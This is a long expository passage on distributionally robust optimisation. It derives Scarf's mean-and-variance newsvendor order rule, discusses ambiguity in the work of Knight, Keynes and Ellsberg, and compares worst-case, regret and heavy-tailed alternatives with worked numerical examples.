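# The founding results of distributionally robust optimisation: Scarf's newsvendor rule, maxmin expected utility and data-driven sets of distributions

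## Choosing when the probabilities are not known

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a branch of mathematical optimisation for decisions whose results depend on chance. The ordinary approach requires a probability for every possible result and picks the decision with the best average. DRO requires only an ambiguity set, which is a set of probability distributions, any of which might be the right one. Each decision has a worst-case expectation, which is its lowest expected profit (or highest expected cost) across the set, and DRO picks the decision whose worst-case expectation is best.

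The idea has separate origins in inventory management and economic theory. The inventory problem is easier to start with, because a seller who knows the probabilities can solve it in a few lines.

### A seller who knows the distribution of demand

In the newsvendor problem, a seller chooses one order quantity before seeing demand. A newspaper seller, for example, buys copies wholesale in the morning and sells them at a higher price during the day. Leftover copies are worthless by evening, and the seller loses sales if the copies run out. The economist Francis Edgeworth studied a version in 1888 in which a bank decides how much cash to hold against random withdrawals. Operations researchers now use the model for many decisions about stock and capacity.

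Let p be the price, c the unit cost, q the order and D the demand, which is random. The seller sells whichever is smaller, the order or the demand, so

profit = p·min(q, D) − cq.

A small identity makes this easier to handle. Write (D − q)+ for the shortage, meaning D − q when demand exceeds the order and zero otherwise. Then min(q, D) = D − (D − q)+. With an order of 125 and demand of 140, for instance, sales are 140 − 15 = 125; with demand of 90 the shortage is zero and sales are 90. Taking expected values, with E for "expected value of" and μ for mean demand, gives

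expected profit = pμ − cq − p·E[(D − q)+].

The demand distribution affects the expected profit only through its mean and the expected shortage, so a seller who knows the mean and can bound the expected shortage can also bound the expected profit.

To find the best order, consider adding one more unit to an order of q. The unit costs c for certain and earns p only if demand turns out to exceed q, so it adds p·P(D > q) − c to expected profit. The gain shrinks as q grows, because large demands are less likely than moderate ones. The seller should keep adding units until P(D > q) has fallen to c/p, which is the same as

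P(D ≤ q) = 1 − c/p.

The number on the right is the critical ratio. The best order is a quantile of demand, the smallest quantity that covers all demand with probability at least equal to the critical ratio. A product that costs the seller little and sells at a high price has a ratio near 1, which justifies a large stock. When the margin is thin, the ratio is near 0 and the seller should expect to run out most days.

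Suppose the price is 10, the unit cost is 2, and demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 30. (This distribution allows negative demand, but with a probability of about 4 in 10,000.) The critical ratio is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Demand stays below its mean plus 0.84 standard deviations with probability 0.8, so the best order is 100 + 0.84 × 30, or about 125. The expected profit is then about 716. A seller who knew demand in advance would average 800, so the uncertainty costs about 84 even with the best order.

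Ordering the mean, 100, would bring in about 680. Planning for the average as if it were certain is a common mistake, usually called the "flaw of averages", as it is in Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's long survey of the field, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024).

### When the distribution is unknown

All of this assumed that the seller knows the distribution of demand. In the lecture slides *Stochastic Programming*, Shapiro (2019) defends the assumption for repeated orders, where past records allow an estimate. A new product has no such records, and an old one may have few. Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, observe that the mean, standard deviation and range of demand are much easier to estimate from past data than the whole distribution.

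However, very different distributions can have the same mean and standard deviation. Each distribution in this table has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and the price and cost are still 10 and 2.

| Demand | Best order | Expected profit at best order | Expected profit from ordering 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 125 | 716 | 716 |
| 70 or 130, equally likely | 130 | 740 | 725 |
| 90 with probability 0.9, 190 with probability 0.1 | 90 | 720 | 685 |

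In the last row the best order is below the mean, although the critical ratio is as high as before. A seller who assumes normal demand there gives up 35, about 5 per cent of the attainable profit. That loss is tolerable, so the normal assumption does fairly well at these prices. But the seller cannot tell from the two estimated numbers which row applies, or whether a distribution missing from the table would cause a larger loss.

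When past demand has been recorded, the obvious approach is sample-average approximation, which optimises as if the true distribution were the empirical one, with equal probability on each observation. In the newsvendor problem, this means choosing the order that would have done best on past data. *Beyond Expected Profit* (2026), a study of risk-averse sellers, shows that the seller can find this order by sorting the observations and choosing the one at the critical quantile.

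Suppose ten past days brought demands of 62, 71, 84, 90, 97, 103, 108, 119, 134 and 152. With a critical ratio of 0.8, the rule selects the eighth smallest, 119. Every order from 119 to 134 does equally well on these ten days, and the usual convention is to take the smallest. Had the eighth value been 109, the order would have been 109, ten units lower because of a single observation.

The sample also overstates, on average, how much the chosen order will earn, because the seller picks the order that fits the sample's chance features and then evaluates it on the same sample. On those ten days an order of 119 would have earned 734 a day on average. If demand is actually normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, the same order earns about 714. The error varies from sample to sample. Statisticians call this overfitting, and Kuhn and colleagues list other names for it, including the optimizer's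 curse.

More data reduces the problem. *What is the Value of Censored Data* (2026) traces the results for the newsvendor. Probabilistic bounds on the relative regret of sample-average approximation appeared in 2015. Relative regret is the extra cost from not knowing the distribution, as a share of the lowest attainable cost. Cheung and Simchi-Levi supplied matching lower bounds in 2019, and the 2026 paper computes the worst-case performance exactly for every sample size. A seller can use these results to judge how far to trust sample-average approximation, but they don't provide a different order for a seller who has only ten observations and wants some protection.

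### Risk and ambiguity

Economists distinguished known from unknown probabilities well before anyone had a method for choosing when they were unknown. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances, either by calculation or, as an insurer does, from statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group. Later writers mostly call Knight's uncertainty "ambiguity", and this report does the same, meaning that the decision maker is unsure which distribution is right.

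Keynes made a similar point with two urns in *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921. One urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls. The other holds them in unknown proportion, with no reason to expect one colour more than the other. The probability of drawing white is one half for both, but there is much less evidence for that probability with the second urn. Keynes called the amount of evidence the "weight" of an argument. New evidence always increases the weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

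It is disputed whether people should decide differently when they do not know the probabilities. Knight himself held that the distinction between known and unknown probabilities makes no practical difference to a single decision taken in isolation, because the person forms an estimate, expresses it as a probability and treats it like any other. On that view, a newsvendor placing one order under ambiguity should choose a best-guess distribution and order its 0.8 quantile.

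Axiomatic work from the 1940s onward produced a stronger version of the same position. Leonard Savage and others started from conditions that seemed to define rational choice and deduced that a rational person acts as if holding definite probabilities, even for events without statistics. SUERF's *Radical uncertainty* recounts that Milton Friedman, who had worked with Savage, was setting Knight's distinction aside by the 1960s. Keynes accepted a similar argument from the philosopher Frank Ramsey for a while, then returned to his earlier opinion.

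Actual choices fit the theory less well. When offered a bet on either of two urns like Keynes's, many people prefer the urn whose contents they know, a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. This preference only shows how people behave, and someone who accepts Savage's conditions can call it a mistake. Justifying a different treatment of ambiguity therefore requires explaining what a reasonable person could do instead of naming one distribution.

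### The worst case over a set of distributions

By the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed a candidate rule, the minimax criterion, which ranks each decision by its worst possible outcome and selects the one whose worst outcome is least bad. The simplest form of the criterion uses no probabilities, and it gives the newsvendor peculiar advice.

Suppose the seller knows only that demand will lie between 40 and 160. For any order q of 40 or more, the lowest profit is 400 − 2q, which occurs when demand is 40. The safest order is therefore 40, which guarantees a profit of 320. The answer changes if the seller instead minimises the cost cq + p(D − q)+, which includes the lost revenue of 10 for each unit of unmet demand. Shapiro's slides use this form, with no charge for holding leftover stock. The worst case is then a demand of 160, and the safest order is 160.

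The two answers differ because profit equals pD minus this cost, and pD varies with demand. Low demand is bad for profit whatever the seller does, while high demand is bad for cost unless the seller has stocked up. Minimising expected cost and maximising expected profit agree when every distribution under consideration has the same mean, since the expected value of pD is then constant. This is one reason it helps to bring probabilities back in.

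Wald's statistical work already did so. What Wald called the risk of a decision was its expected loss under a given distribution, and the maximum ran over the distributions that might be true. Nearly the same construction, applied to optimisation problems, is DRO. In the notation of Kuhn and colleagues, slightly simplified, the problem is

min over x in X of max over P in A of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)],

where x is the decision, X the collection of permitted decisions, Z the uncertain quantity, ℓ(x, Z) the loss, and E_P the expected value when Z has distribution P. A is the ambiguity set. For a seller counting profit, the minimum and maximum trade places:

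max over q ≥ 0 of min over P in A of E_P[p·min(q, D) − cq].

The inner step finds the least favourable distribution for a fixed decision, so two order quantities can have different worst distributions. In general, the seller therefore cannot first find a single worst distribution in A and then plan for it, although in some problems there is a distribution for which this works.

Two older methods are extreme cases of this formula. Stochastic programming, which George Dantzig and E. M. L. Beale introduced separately in 1955, uses a single distribution, as in the newsvendor problem with a known demand distribution. Robust optimisation, which began with a 1973 paper by Allen Soyster, uses no probabilities and guards against the worst outcome in a set of possible outcomes. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022) show in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that DRO includes both.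 If A has one member, the problem is a stochastic program. If A contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, the problem becomes robust optimisation, because an average can never exceed the largest value being averaged, and a distribution that puts all its probability on the worst outcome reaches that value.

The interesting cases lie between these extremes. Fixing the mean at 100 rules out a demand that is always 40, and limiting the standard deviation rules out more distributions. How large A should be depends on what the seller knows, and much of the later research is about using data to build a set that is large enough to contain the true distribution but not so large that the recommended decision is too cautious.

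Some pessimism remains by design, but a decision maker need not consider only the worst distribution. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the worst and the best expected cost. Rahimian and Mehrotra note that putting weight on the best case typically makes the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, a search that can find no improvement nearby has found the best solution. Taking the maximum over distributions preserves convexity, while taking the minimum generally destroys it, so the pessimistic version has a computational advantage whether or not pessimism is wise.

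Herbert Scarf published his newsvendor study in 1958. The Czech mathematician Jitka Žáčková, later known as Dupačová, took up minimax problems of this type in 1966, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published their axioms for choice with a set of probability distributions in 1989. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye gave distributionally robust optimisation its current name in a 2010 paper. In 2018, Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn published a paper on sets built from Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

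## Scarf's order quantity from the mean and variance of demand

Herbert Scarf joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, in 1954 with a new doctorate in mathematics and left for Stanford in 1957, according to the curriculum vitae in Scarf (2002), *Online Companion for Inventory Theory*. RAND issued *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* as a paper in 1957. It appeared the next year as a nine-page chapter of *Studies in the Mathematical Theory of Inventory and Production*, which Scarf edited with Kenneth Arrow and Samuel Karlin. Scarf listed this result first when he reviewed his career in inventory theory for the fiftieth anniversary issue of *Operations Research*, according to Du, Han and Zuluaga (2012), *A distribution-free risk-reward newsvendor model*.

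Scarf's newsvendor sells above cost and knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand, and that demand cannot be negative. The ambiguity set therefore contains every distribution on the non-negative numbers with that mean and variance. Li, Mao and Valimoradi (2025), in *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem*, point out that ranking orders by their worst-case expected profit makes the seller risk-neutral. Under any one distribution, only the average profit counts, so the seller's caution comes entirely from not knowing which distribution is right.

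Expected profit is pμ − cq − p·E[(D − q)+], and every distribution in the set has the same μ. For a given order q, the worst distribution is therefore the one with the largest expected shortage, E[(D − q)+].

### The largest possible shortage

The derivation here is the one in Gallego and Moon (1993), *The distribution free newsboy problem*, whose abstract calls it "very compact". Singh and Zhang (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor with Moment Constraints*, report that Gallego and Moon also considered it easier to interpret than Scarf's. It starts by writing the shortage in terms of the gap between demand and the order:

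(D − q)+ = ½(|D − q| + (D − q)).

If demand exceeds the order by 15, both terms in the bracket equal 15, and half their sum is 15. If demand falls 15 below the order, the terms cancel and the shortage is zero. Taking expected values gives

E[(D − q)+] = ½(E|D − q| − (q − μ)).

Only E|D − q|, the average size of the gap, depends on the unknown shape of the distribution. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, because the difference between the two is a variance. The average gap is therefore at most the square root of E[(D − q)²]. That last quantity is something the seller can compute, since the average squared distance of demand from any point q is the variance plus the squared distance from q to the mean:

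E[(D − q)²] = σ² + (q − μ)².

Let r stand for the square root of σ² + (q − μ)². Then, for every distribution in the set,

E[(D − q)+] ≤ ½(r − (q − μ)).

A bound of this kind might be too pessimistic, if no distribution in the set came close to it. Here one distribution reaches it exactly. The average gap equals r only if the gap has no variance, which means that demand always misses the order by the same amount, r, on one side or the other. Demand must then be either q − r or q + r. The two probabilities follow from the mean. For the average to be μ, the higher value must have probability

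½(1 − (q − μ)/r).

The variance then equals σ², because the squared gap between demand and q is always r², and r² − (q − μ)² = σ². Vega-Amaya and Luque-Vásquez (2023) state in *A note on compact and σ-compact subsets of probability measures* that this two-point distribution is the only one to attain the bound. It belongs to Scarf's set provided that q − r is not negative, which matters only for small orders.

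A different proof puts a parabola above the shortage function, and that method extends to many other ambiguity sets.

### The best order

The seller's worst-case expected profit from an order q is now an explicit function:

pμ − cq − (p/2)(r − (q − μ)).

Each distribution gives an expected profit that is concave in q, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the one before, and the lowest of many concave functions is itself concave. The maximum is therefore where the slope is zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives

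(q − μ)/r = 1 − 2c/p = 2η − 1,

where η is the critical ratio, 1 − c/p. Since r also contains q, one more step of algebra is necessary to isolate the order:

q = μ + (σ/2)·(2η − 1)/√(η(1 − η)).

This is Scarf's rule. Putting the order back into the profit function gives the worst-case expected profit,

(p − c)μ − σ√(c(p − c)).

In the earlier example the critical ratio is 0.8. The fraction in the rule is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and half the standard deviation is 15, so the order is 100 + 22.5 = 122.5. The distance r is the square root of 900 + 506.25, which is 37.5. The worst distribution therefore puts demand at 85 or at 160, and the higher value has probability ½(1 − 22.5/37.5) = 0.2.

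Mean demand is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 160 = 68 + 32 = 100. The variance is 0.8 × 15² + 0.2 × 60² = 180 + 720 = 900, so the standard deviation is 30. The seller runs short by 37.5 units one day in five, so the expected shortage is 7.5 units. Expected profit is 1,000 − 245 − 75 = 680. The formula gives the same result, 8 × 100 − 30 × √16 = 800 − 120 = 680.

An order of 122.5 thus earns at least 680 on average under every distribution with this mean and variance, and more under most. It earns an average of 717.5 if demand is 70 or 130 with equal probability, and 687.5 if demand is 90 with probability 0.9 and 190 otherwise.

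Du and colleagues report that Scarf interpreted (p − c)μ in the profit formula as the profit from a demand that always equals its mean, and the part after the minus sign as a loss caused by incomplete information about demand. In the example this loss is 120. A good part of it is ordinary risk that better knowledge of the distribution could not remove, since even the seller who knew that demand was normal lost about 84 to uncertainty.

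The rule behaves differently for cheap and expensive goods. This table uses the price, mean and standard deviation from the example and changes only the unit cost.

| Unit cost | Order | Worst demand (probability of the higher value) | Worst-case expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 90 or 190 (0.1) | 810 |
| 2 | 122.5 | 85 or 160 (0.2) | 680 |
| 5 | 100 | 70 or 130 (0.5) | 350 |
| 8 | 77.5 | 40 or 115 (0.8) | 80 |
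| 9 | 60 | 10 or 110 (0.9) | 10 |

The seller orders more than mean demand when the price is more than twice the cost, and less when it is below twice the cost. At exactly twice the cost, the order equals the mean, however variable demand is. Otherwise, more variability moves the order further above or below the mean. If the standard deviation in the example rose from 30 to 60, the order would rise to 145 and the guaranteed profit would fall to 560. Protecting against the worst distribution can therefore mean holding more stock. It does here because a unit costs 2 and sells for 10, so the seller loses more money by running out than by having stock left over.

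If unsold units fetch a salvage value s, the same rule applies with p − s in place of the price and c − s in place of the cost. With a salvage value of 1, the seller in the example would order about 137.

### When the seller should order nothing

The bound on the shortage holds for every order, but the two-point distribution that attains it has its lower value at q − r, and demand cannot be negative. Squaring both sides of q ≥ r shows that the lower value is non-negative only when

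q ≥ (μ² + σ²)/(2μ).

The right-hand side is 54.5 in the example, far below the order of 122.5. For orders below that threshold, the formula relies on a distribution that the seller has ruled out, and the true worst case is milder.

Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, give the worst distribution, which is the same for every order below the threshold. Demand is zero with probability σ²/(μ² + σ²) and otherwise equals (μ² + σ²)/μ. In the example, demand is zero about 8 per cent of the time and 109 the rest of the time. Expected sales are then q times the probability of positive demand, μ²/(μ² + σ²).

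No distribution in the set can do worse. When the order is exactly at the threshold, the earlier bound is still attainable, and expected sales are at least μ/2. Whatever demand turns out to be, a smaller order sells at least a proportional share of what the threshold order would sell. Half the stock, for instance, sells at least half as much, and more than half when demand is positive but below the threshold order. Reducing the order therefore reduces the lower bound on expected sales by at most the same proportion, and under the distribution that puts weight on zero demand, expected sales fall by exactly that proportion.

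For small orders, the worst-case expected profit is thus

q·(p·μ²/(μ² + σ²) − c),

a straight line through zero. If the bracket is positive, the seller gains by ordering, the line rises as far as the threshold, and Scarf's formula gives the best order beyond it. If the bracket is negative, each unit loses money in the worst case. Concavity then rules out a recovery at larger orders, so the best order is zero. The bracket is negative when η is less than σ²/(μ² + σ²). Li and colleagues explain the condition in terms of the fraction μ²/(μ² + σ²), the worst-case probability that any customer comes at all. When that probability is below c/p, the seller cannot expect to recover the cost of even one unit.

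Scarf's profit formula gives the same cut-off, since (p − c)μ − σ√(c(p − c)) is negative when η is below this value. In the example the cut-off is 900/10,900, or about 0.083, so the seller stops ordering only when the unit cost rises above about 9.17.

At a unit cost of 9.5, the rule without the exception would recommend an order of about 38, and its supposed worst distribution would include a demand of about −31. Under the permitted distribution in which demand is 0 or 109, that order loses about 12 on average, while ordering nothing loses nothing. But ordering nothing can forgo a profit. If demand were 70 or 130, the 38 units would sell out every day and earn 19.

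Even cheap goods can fall below the cut-off if demand varies enough. If the price is 10 and the cost 2 as before, but the standard deviation is 200, twice the mean, the cut-off is 40,000/50,000 = 0.8, equal to the critical ratio. Under the worst distribution, demand is 0 with probability 0.8 and 500 with probability 0.2. Each unit costs 2 and brings in 10 with probability 0.2, so the seller's worst-case expected profit is zero for every order from 0 to 250. Das and colleagues note that all of these orders are optimal at exactly this boundary.

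### The worst distribution depends on the order

Demand of 85 with probability 0.8 and 160 with probability 0.2 is the worst case for an order of 122.5, not a prediction about customers. A different order has a different worst case. With the original price and cost, four possible orders give these results.

| Order | Worst demand | Probability of the higher value | Expected shortage | Worst-case expected profit |
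|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 51.5 or 118.5 | 0.72 | 24.3 | 587 |
| 100 | 70 or 130 | 0.50 | 15.0 | 650 |
| 122.5 | 85 or 160 | 0.20 | 7.5 | 680 |
| 160 | 92.9 or 227.1 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 645 |

This can be pictured as a game in which an opponent sees the order and then picks the distribution with the largest expected shortage, given the mean and variance. If the order is small, the opponent makes a moderately high demand common, but if it is large, a moderate demand would cause no shortage, so the opponent chooses a distribution with a rare and very high demand. *A Minimax Ordering Policy for the Infinite Stage Dynamic Inventory Problem* also treats the seller's situation as a zero-sum game against nature, and extends the known-mean-and-variance assumption to orders over many periods, with distributions that may change from one period to the next.

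The worst distribution also depends on the unit cost, as the earlier table shows, whereas a sensible forecast of demand would not. If a supplier cut the unit cost from 2 to 1, the worst distribution at the best order would change from a demand of 85 or 160 to a demand of 90 or 190, although nothing about the customers had changed.

Under the worst distribution for an order of 122.5, the probability that demand exceeds the order is 0.2, which equals c/p. This is the condition for the best order when the distribution is known, so 122.5 is also a best order against that distribution. Even a seller who knew that demand would be 85 or 160, with these probabilities, could not expect to earn more than 680. No order can therefore guarantee an expected profit above 680 over this set.

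Yet a seller could not have found the order of 122.5 by planning for that distribution alone, because every order between 85 and 160 has an expected profit of 680 under it. In that range, each extra unit costs 2 and earns 10 with probability 0.2. The orders differ only under other distributions in the set, where expected profit can fall to 587 for an order of 85 and to 645 for an order of 160.

### Fixed costs, several products and an uncertain mean

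Gallego and Moon used the short proof to extend the rule to a fixed ordering charge, a second chance to buy, deliveries of uncertain size, and several products that share a limited resource. If the seller has no stock, a fixed charge does not change which positive order is best. The seller places that order if the charge is less than the order's worst-case expected profit before the charge, which is 680 in the example.

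With several products, the worst-case expected total profit is the sum of each product's worst case, because expected total profit doesn't depend on how the demands move together. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) restates the problem with a spending limit and solves it with a Lagrange multiplier, an extra charge on each unit of money spent. Suppose a seller stocks two products that each sell for 10, cost 2 and have mean demand of 100, with standard deviations of 30 and 60. Without a limit, the seller orders 122.5 and 145 units, which cost 535 in total. With only 440 to spend, the seller should order about 107 and 113. Scarf's rule would give the same orders if each unit cost about 3.9 instead of 2.

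All of these results treat the mean and the variance as known. If the true mean is 90 instead of 100, an order of 122.5 guarantees only about 596. A seller who trusts a range more than a single figure can enlarge the set of distributions to cover it, but which end of the range is unfavourable depends on whether the seller is minimising cost or maximising profit. Vega-Amaya and Luque-Vásquez consider a mean between two limits and a variance below an upper limit, and recommend Scarf's formula with the highest mean and variance. That choice minimises the worst-case cost when cost includes the revenue from lost sales. But their theorem is about expected profit, for which the lowest mean is the unfavourable one, because fewer customers reduce profit at any order.

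The difference is small in the example. When the mean is anywhere from 90 to 110 and the standard deviation is at most 30, using the highest mean in the formula gives an order of 132.5 and a guaranteed profit of about 587, while using the lowest gives an order of 112.5 and a guaranteed profit of 600.

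## How cautious Scarf's rule is, and what has been offered instead

In the example, Scarf's rule protects the seller against demand that is always either 85 or 160 units, and no product sells that way. Wang, Glynn and Ye (2013), in *Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems*, object that such worst cases are often unrealistic, and that a seller who guards against them may do poorly in likelier conditions. Merzifonluoğlu and Geunes (2022), in *Adjusted Distributionally Robust Bounds on Expected Loss Functions*, add that the two demand values change with the order quantity, and report that practitioners have not widely adopted the model. Researchers still build on it. For instance, Foussoul and Goyal (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor on a Metric*, use Scarf's formula to stock many warehouses at once.

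The two-point distribution affects the seller only through the order it leads to, so the objection matters if that order earns much less than it should under realistic demand.

### Tests against ordinary demand

Scarf first tested the rule in the original paper, as Das and colleagues report, using a normal approximation to Poisson demand (the usual model for counts of independent arrivals) with mean and variance both 50. The rule's order was very close to the best order for critical ratios between 0.05 and 0.95, and larger than the best order above that range. At a ratio of 0.9 both orders are about 59. At 0.95 the rule gives 65 and the best order is 62, and at 0.99 the rule gives 85 and the best order is 66. Gallego and Moon later compared profits under normal demand in *The distribution free newsboy problem*, and found no significant loss from using the rule over a large range of ratios.

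In the example, Scarf's order of 122.5 earns 715.7 on average if demand is normal, about 0.05 per cent less than the best order.

This table keeps the price, mean and standard deviation the same but lowers the purchase cost, which raises the critical ratio. The fourth column shows how much expected profit the seller loses by using Scarf's order when demand is normal. The last column shows how much guaranteed profit the seller loses by ordering for normal demand instead.

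| Critical ratio | Scarf's order | Order for normal demand | Loss from Scarf's order if demand is normal | Loss from the normal order in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 122.5 | 125 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 162 | 149 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 248 | 170 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| 0.999 | 574 | 193 | 3.7 | 15.1 |

At a ratio of 0.99, the seller stocks 248 units under Scarf's rule when 170 would be enough. The extra 78 units cost only 0.10 each, so the seller loses 6.8 out of an expected profit of 982, or 0.7%. That percentage makes the rule look better than it is, because the seller would earn most of the 982 with any reasonable order. A seller who knew the distribution would still lose 8.0 to the randomness of demand, and Scarf's order raises this to 14.8. At a ratio of 0.999, assuming normal demand loses four times as much in the worst case as Scarf's order loses when demand is normal.

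The rule does worse when margins are thin and demand is highly variable. Wang and colleagues tested it on exponential demand, where small values are the most common, the tail is long, and the standard deviation equals the mean. They found that the gap between the rule's order and the best order was larger at ratios around 0.5. Suppose the mean and standard deviation are both 50, the price is 10 and the unit cost is 5.1, so the ratio is 0.49. Scarf's rule then gives an order of zero. The best order for exponential demand is about 34 units, which would earn 73 on average.

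When the standard deviation equals the mean, Scarf's seller orders nothing if the ratio is below 0.5. If the unit cost falls from 5.1 to 4.9, the order jumps from zero to 51, while the best order for exponential demand only rises from 34 to 36. The seller then orders too much and gives up about 10 of an attainable expected profit of 80. The gap narrows further from the cut-off. At a ratio of 0.8, Scarf's order is 87.5 and the best order is 80.5, but the seller loses less than 1 of an attainable 239.

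### One heavy-tailed distribution that gives the same orders

Das and colleagues answer the objection differently. They point out that Scarf's order is also the best order for a single fixed distribution. The reason lies in how the expected shortage changes with the order q. One more unit sells only if demand D exceeds q, so under a known distribution the expected shortage falls at the rate P(D > q) as q grows.

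The largest possible shortage over Scarf's set, ½(r − (q − μ)), is also a falling curve that flattens out. Some distribution therefore has exactly this curve as its expected shortage, and the slope of the curve reveals which one:

P(D > q) = ½(1 − (q − μ)/r).

Setting the right-hand side equal to c/p gives Scarf's rule. The formula holds for orders above the threshold from the previous section, which is 54.5 in the example. All the probability below that point is at a demand of zero.

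Apart from the lump at zero, which is why Das and colleagues call it "censored", this is a Student t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal. Demand exceeds 248 one day in a hundred and 400 about one day in 400, which would practically never happen with normal demand. The distribution's variance is infinite, so it lies outside Scarf's set, although every order has the same expected profit under it as in the worst case over the set. Das and colleagues credit Müller and Stoyan with the result for demand that can take any value, and Gallego with its application to inventory.

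The result removes the objection that the worst case changes with the order, because the Student t distribution stays the same. A seller who follows Scarf's rule therefore acts like someone with one fixed belief about demand. Whether that belief is reasonable depends on the product. Das and colleagues review evidence of heavy tails. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested 24 data sets that other researchers thought had power-law tails, where the probability of exceeding a value shrinks like a power of that value. They could not reject a power law for 17 of them, and found good support for one in the sales of bestselling books. Chevalier and Goolsbee put the exponent for books sold on Amazon at about 1.2.

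That evidence helps Scarf's rule less than it may seem to, because the rule uses the variance of demand, and a power law has a finite variance only if its exponent is above 2. With an exponent of 1.2 the variance is infinite, and the standard deviation of past sales would tend to keep rising as records accumulated. Das and colleagues therefore replace the variance with a measure that raises demand to a power α and takes the average, where α can be any number above 1. For high critical ratios, the resulting order is optimal for a distribution whose tail has exponent α. *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand* (2024) also links the order to the tail exponent, for a general class of measures of spread.

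Choosing α above 2 makes the seller less cautious. Das and colleagues take right-skewed, lognormal demand with mean and standard deviation both 50. At a critical ratio of 0.99998, the best order is 1,080. A seller who knows the mean and the average fifth power of demand (α = 5) orders 1,390, while Scarf's rule gives about 5,640. But a few extreme days dominate any estimate of the average fifth power, and a seller with a short record may not have seen any such days.

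Their contamination experiments measure how much heavy-tailed demand it takes for the robust order to do better than the best order for the original distribution. They start from exponential, lognormal or Pareto (power-law) demand, each with mean and standard deviation 50, and mix in a share of the heavy-tailed distribution. As the ratio rises from 0.97 towards 1, the share at which the robust order becomes better falls rapidly towards zero.

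For normal demand in the example, the same test needs only the last two columns of the table. At a ratio of 0.99 the break-even share of contamination is 6.8/(6.8 + 8.0), or 46 per cent. At 0.999 it is 20 per cent, and at 0.9999 below 8 per cent. So a "small amount" of contamination is enough to make the robust order better only for a seller who will accept almost no risk of running out. The test also favours the robust order, because the contaminating distribution is the one for which that order is best.

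### Minimising regret

A seller might care less about the lowest possible expected profit than about how much better another order would have done. An order's regret under a given distribution is the highest expected profit attainable under that distribution minus the order's own expected profit. Such a seller chooses the order whose largest regret over the set of distributions is smallest.

Chen and Xie (2020), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Demand and Yield Randomness*, present regret as a way to avoid the extremes of planning for the worst case and planning for the best. With a known mean and standard deviation, planning for the best case means ordering the mean, whatever the price and cost. Expected sales cannot exceed the mean, and the most favourable demand is almost exactly the mean every day, except for an extremely rare spike that accounts for the whole variance.

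Yue, Chen and Wang (2006), in *Expected Value of Distribution Information for the Newsvendor Problem*, worked out the largest regret an order can produce for a given mean and standard deviation, and how to find the order that minimises it. Regret is also the most a seller should pay to learn the true distribution, hence the paper's title. For a model that includes ordering costs, Zhu and colleagues show that two-point distributions always produce the largest regret, so the seller has to search over only one number.

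In the example the search gives these results.

| Order | Guaranteed expected profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 117.5 (smallest largest regret) | 679 | 39 |
| 122.5 (Scarf) | 680 | 48 |
| 125 (normal demand) | 680 | 54 |

The regret of 48 for Scarf's order of 122.5 arises when demand is 97 on almost 99 days out of 100 and 372 on the rest. A seller who knew this would order 97 and earn 774, while Scarf's order earns 725. Ordering less reduces this regret but increases the regret when demand is 74 or 134, with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44, and the best order is 134. Both regrets equal 39 at an order of 117.5, which cuts the largest regret by about a fifth and lowers the guaranteed profit by only 1.

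The gap is wider in an example that Zhu and colleagues take from Gallego and Moon. Mean demand is 900 with a standard deviation of 122, and the seller also pays 10.10 for each leftover unit and 15.20 for each unit of shortage. When the unit cost is 10, Scarf's rule orders 811 units and has a largest regret of 502. Ordering 831 units reduces the largest regret to 407. Assuming normal demand leads to an order of 800 units and a largest regret of 555.

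They also point out that a regret of 100 can be large or small depending on the total cost, and propose minimising the ratio of the order's cost to the lowest attainable cost. In the same example with a unit cost of 0.2, the order with the smallest regret, 918, can cost 2.03 times the minimum. An order of 911 limits the ratio to 1.65 but raises the largest regret from 460 to 516.

*Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information* (Perakis and Roels, 2008) applies the criterion to other kinds of knowledge about demand, such as its mean, symmetry or a single peak. Suppose the seller knows that mean demand is 100 and that demand lies between 40 and 160, but not the variance. The worst case for profit is then a demand of 40 or 160 with equal probability. Because running out is so expensive at these prices, the order with the best guarantee is 160, the highest possible demand. If demand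 is always 100, the regret from that order is 120. An order of 136 minimises the largest possible regret, which is then 72.

That order is also the best one when demand is uniform between 40 and 160. This fits Perakis and Roels's general finding that distributions with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, perform well under the regret criterion. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy when the seller knows only a range. Zhu and colleagues, who judge by cost ratios, find that with a known mean and range, a triangular distribution and some others with a central peak protect the seller better than the uniform distribution.

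### Adding information about the shape

A seller can also keep Scarf's criterion and shrink the set of distributions, which the regret approach leaves unchanged. One way is to measure how asymmetric demand is. Let h be the share of the variance that comes from days when demand is above its mean. For symmetric demand, h is ½.

The best order follows from a short inequality. Suppose the order exceeds the mean by k, and demand on some day exceeds the mean by y. The shortage y − k is never more than y²/(4k), because y² − 4k(y − k) = (y − 2k)², and a square cannot be negative. Averaging over all days, the expected shortage is at most hσ²/(4k). Balancing this bound against the cost of the extra stock gives

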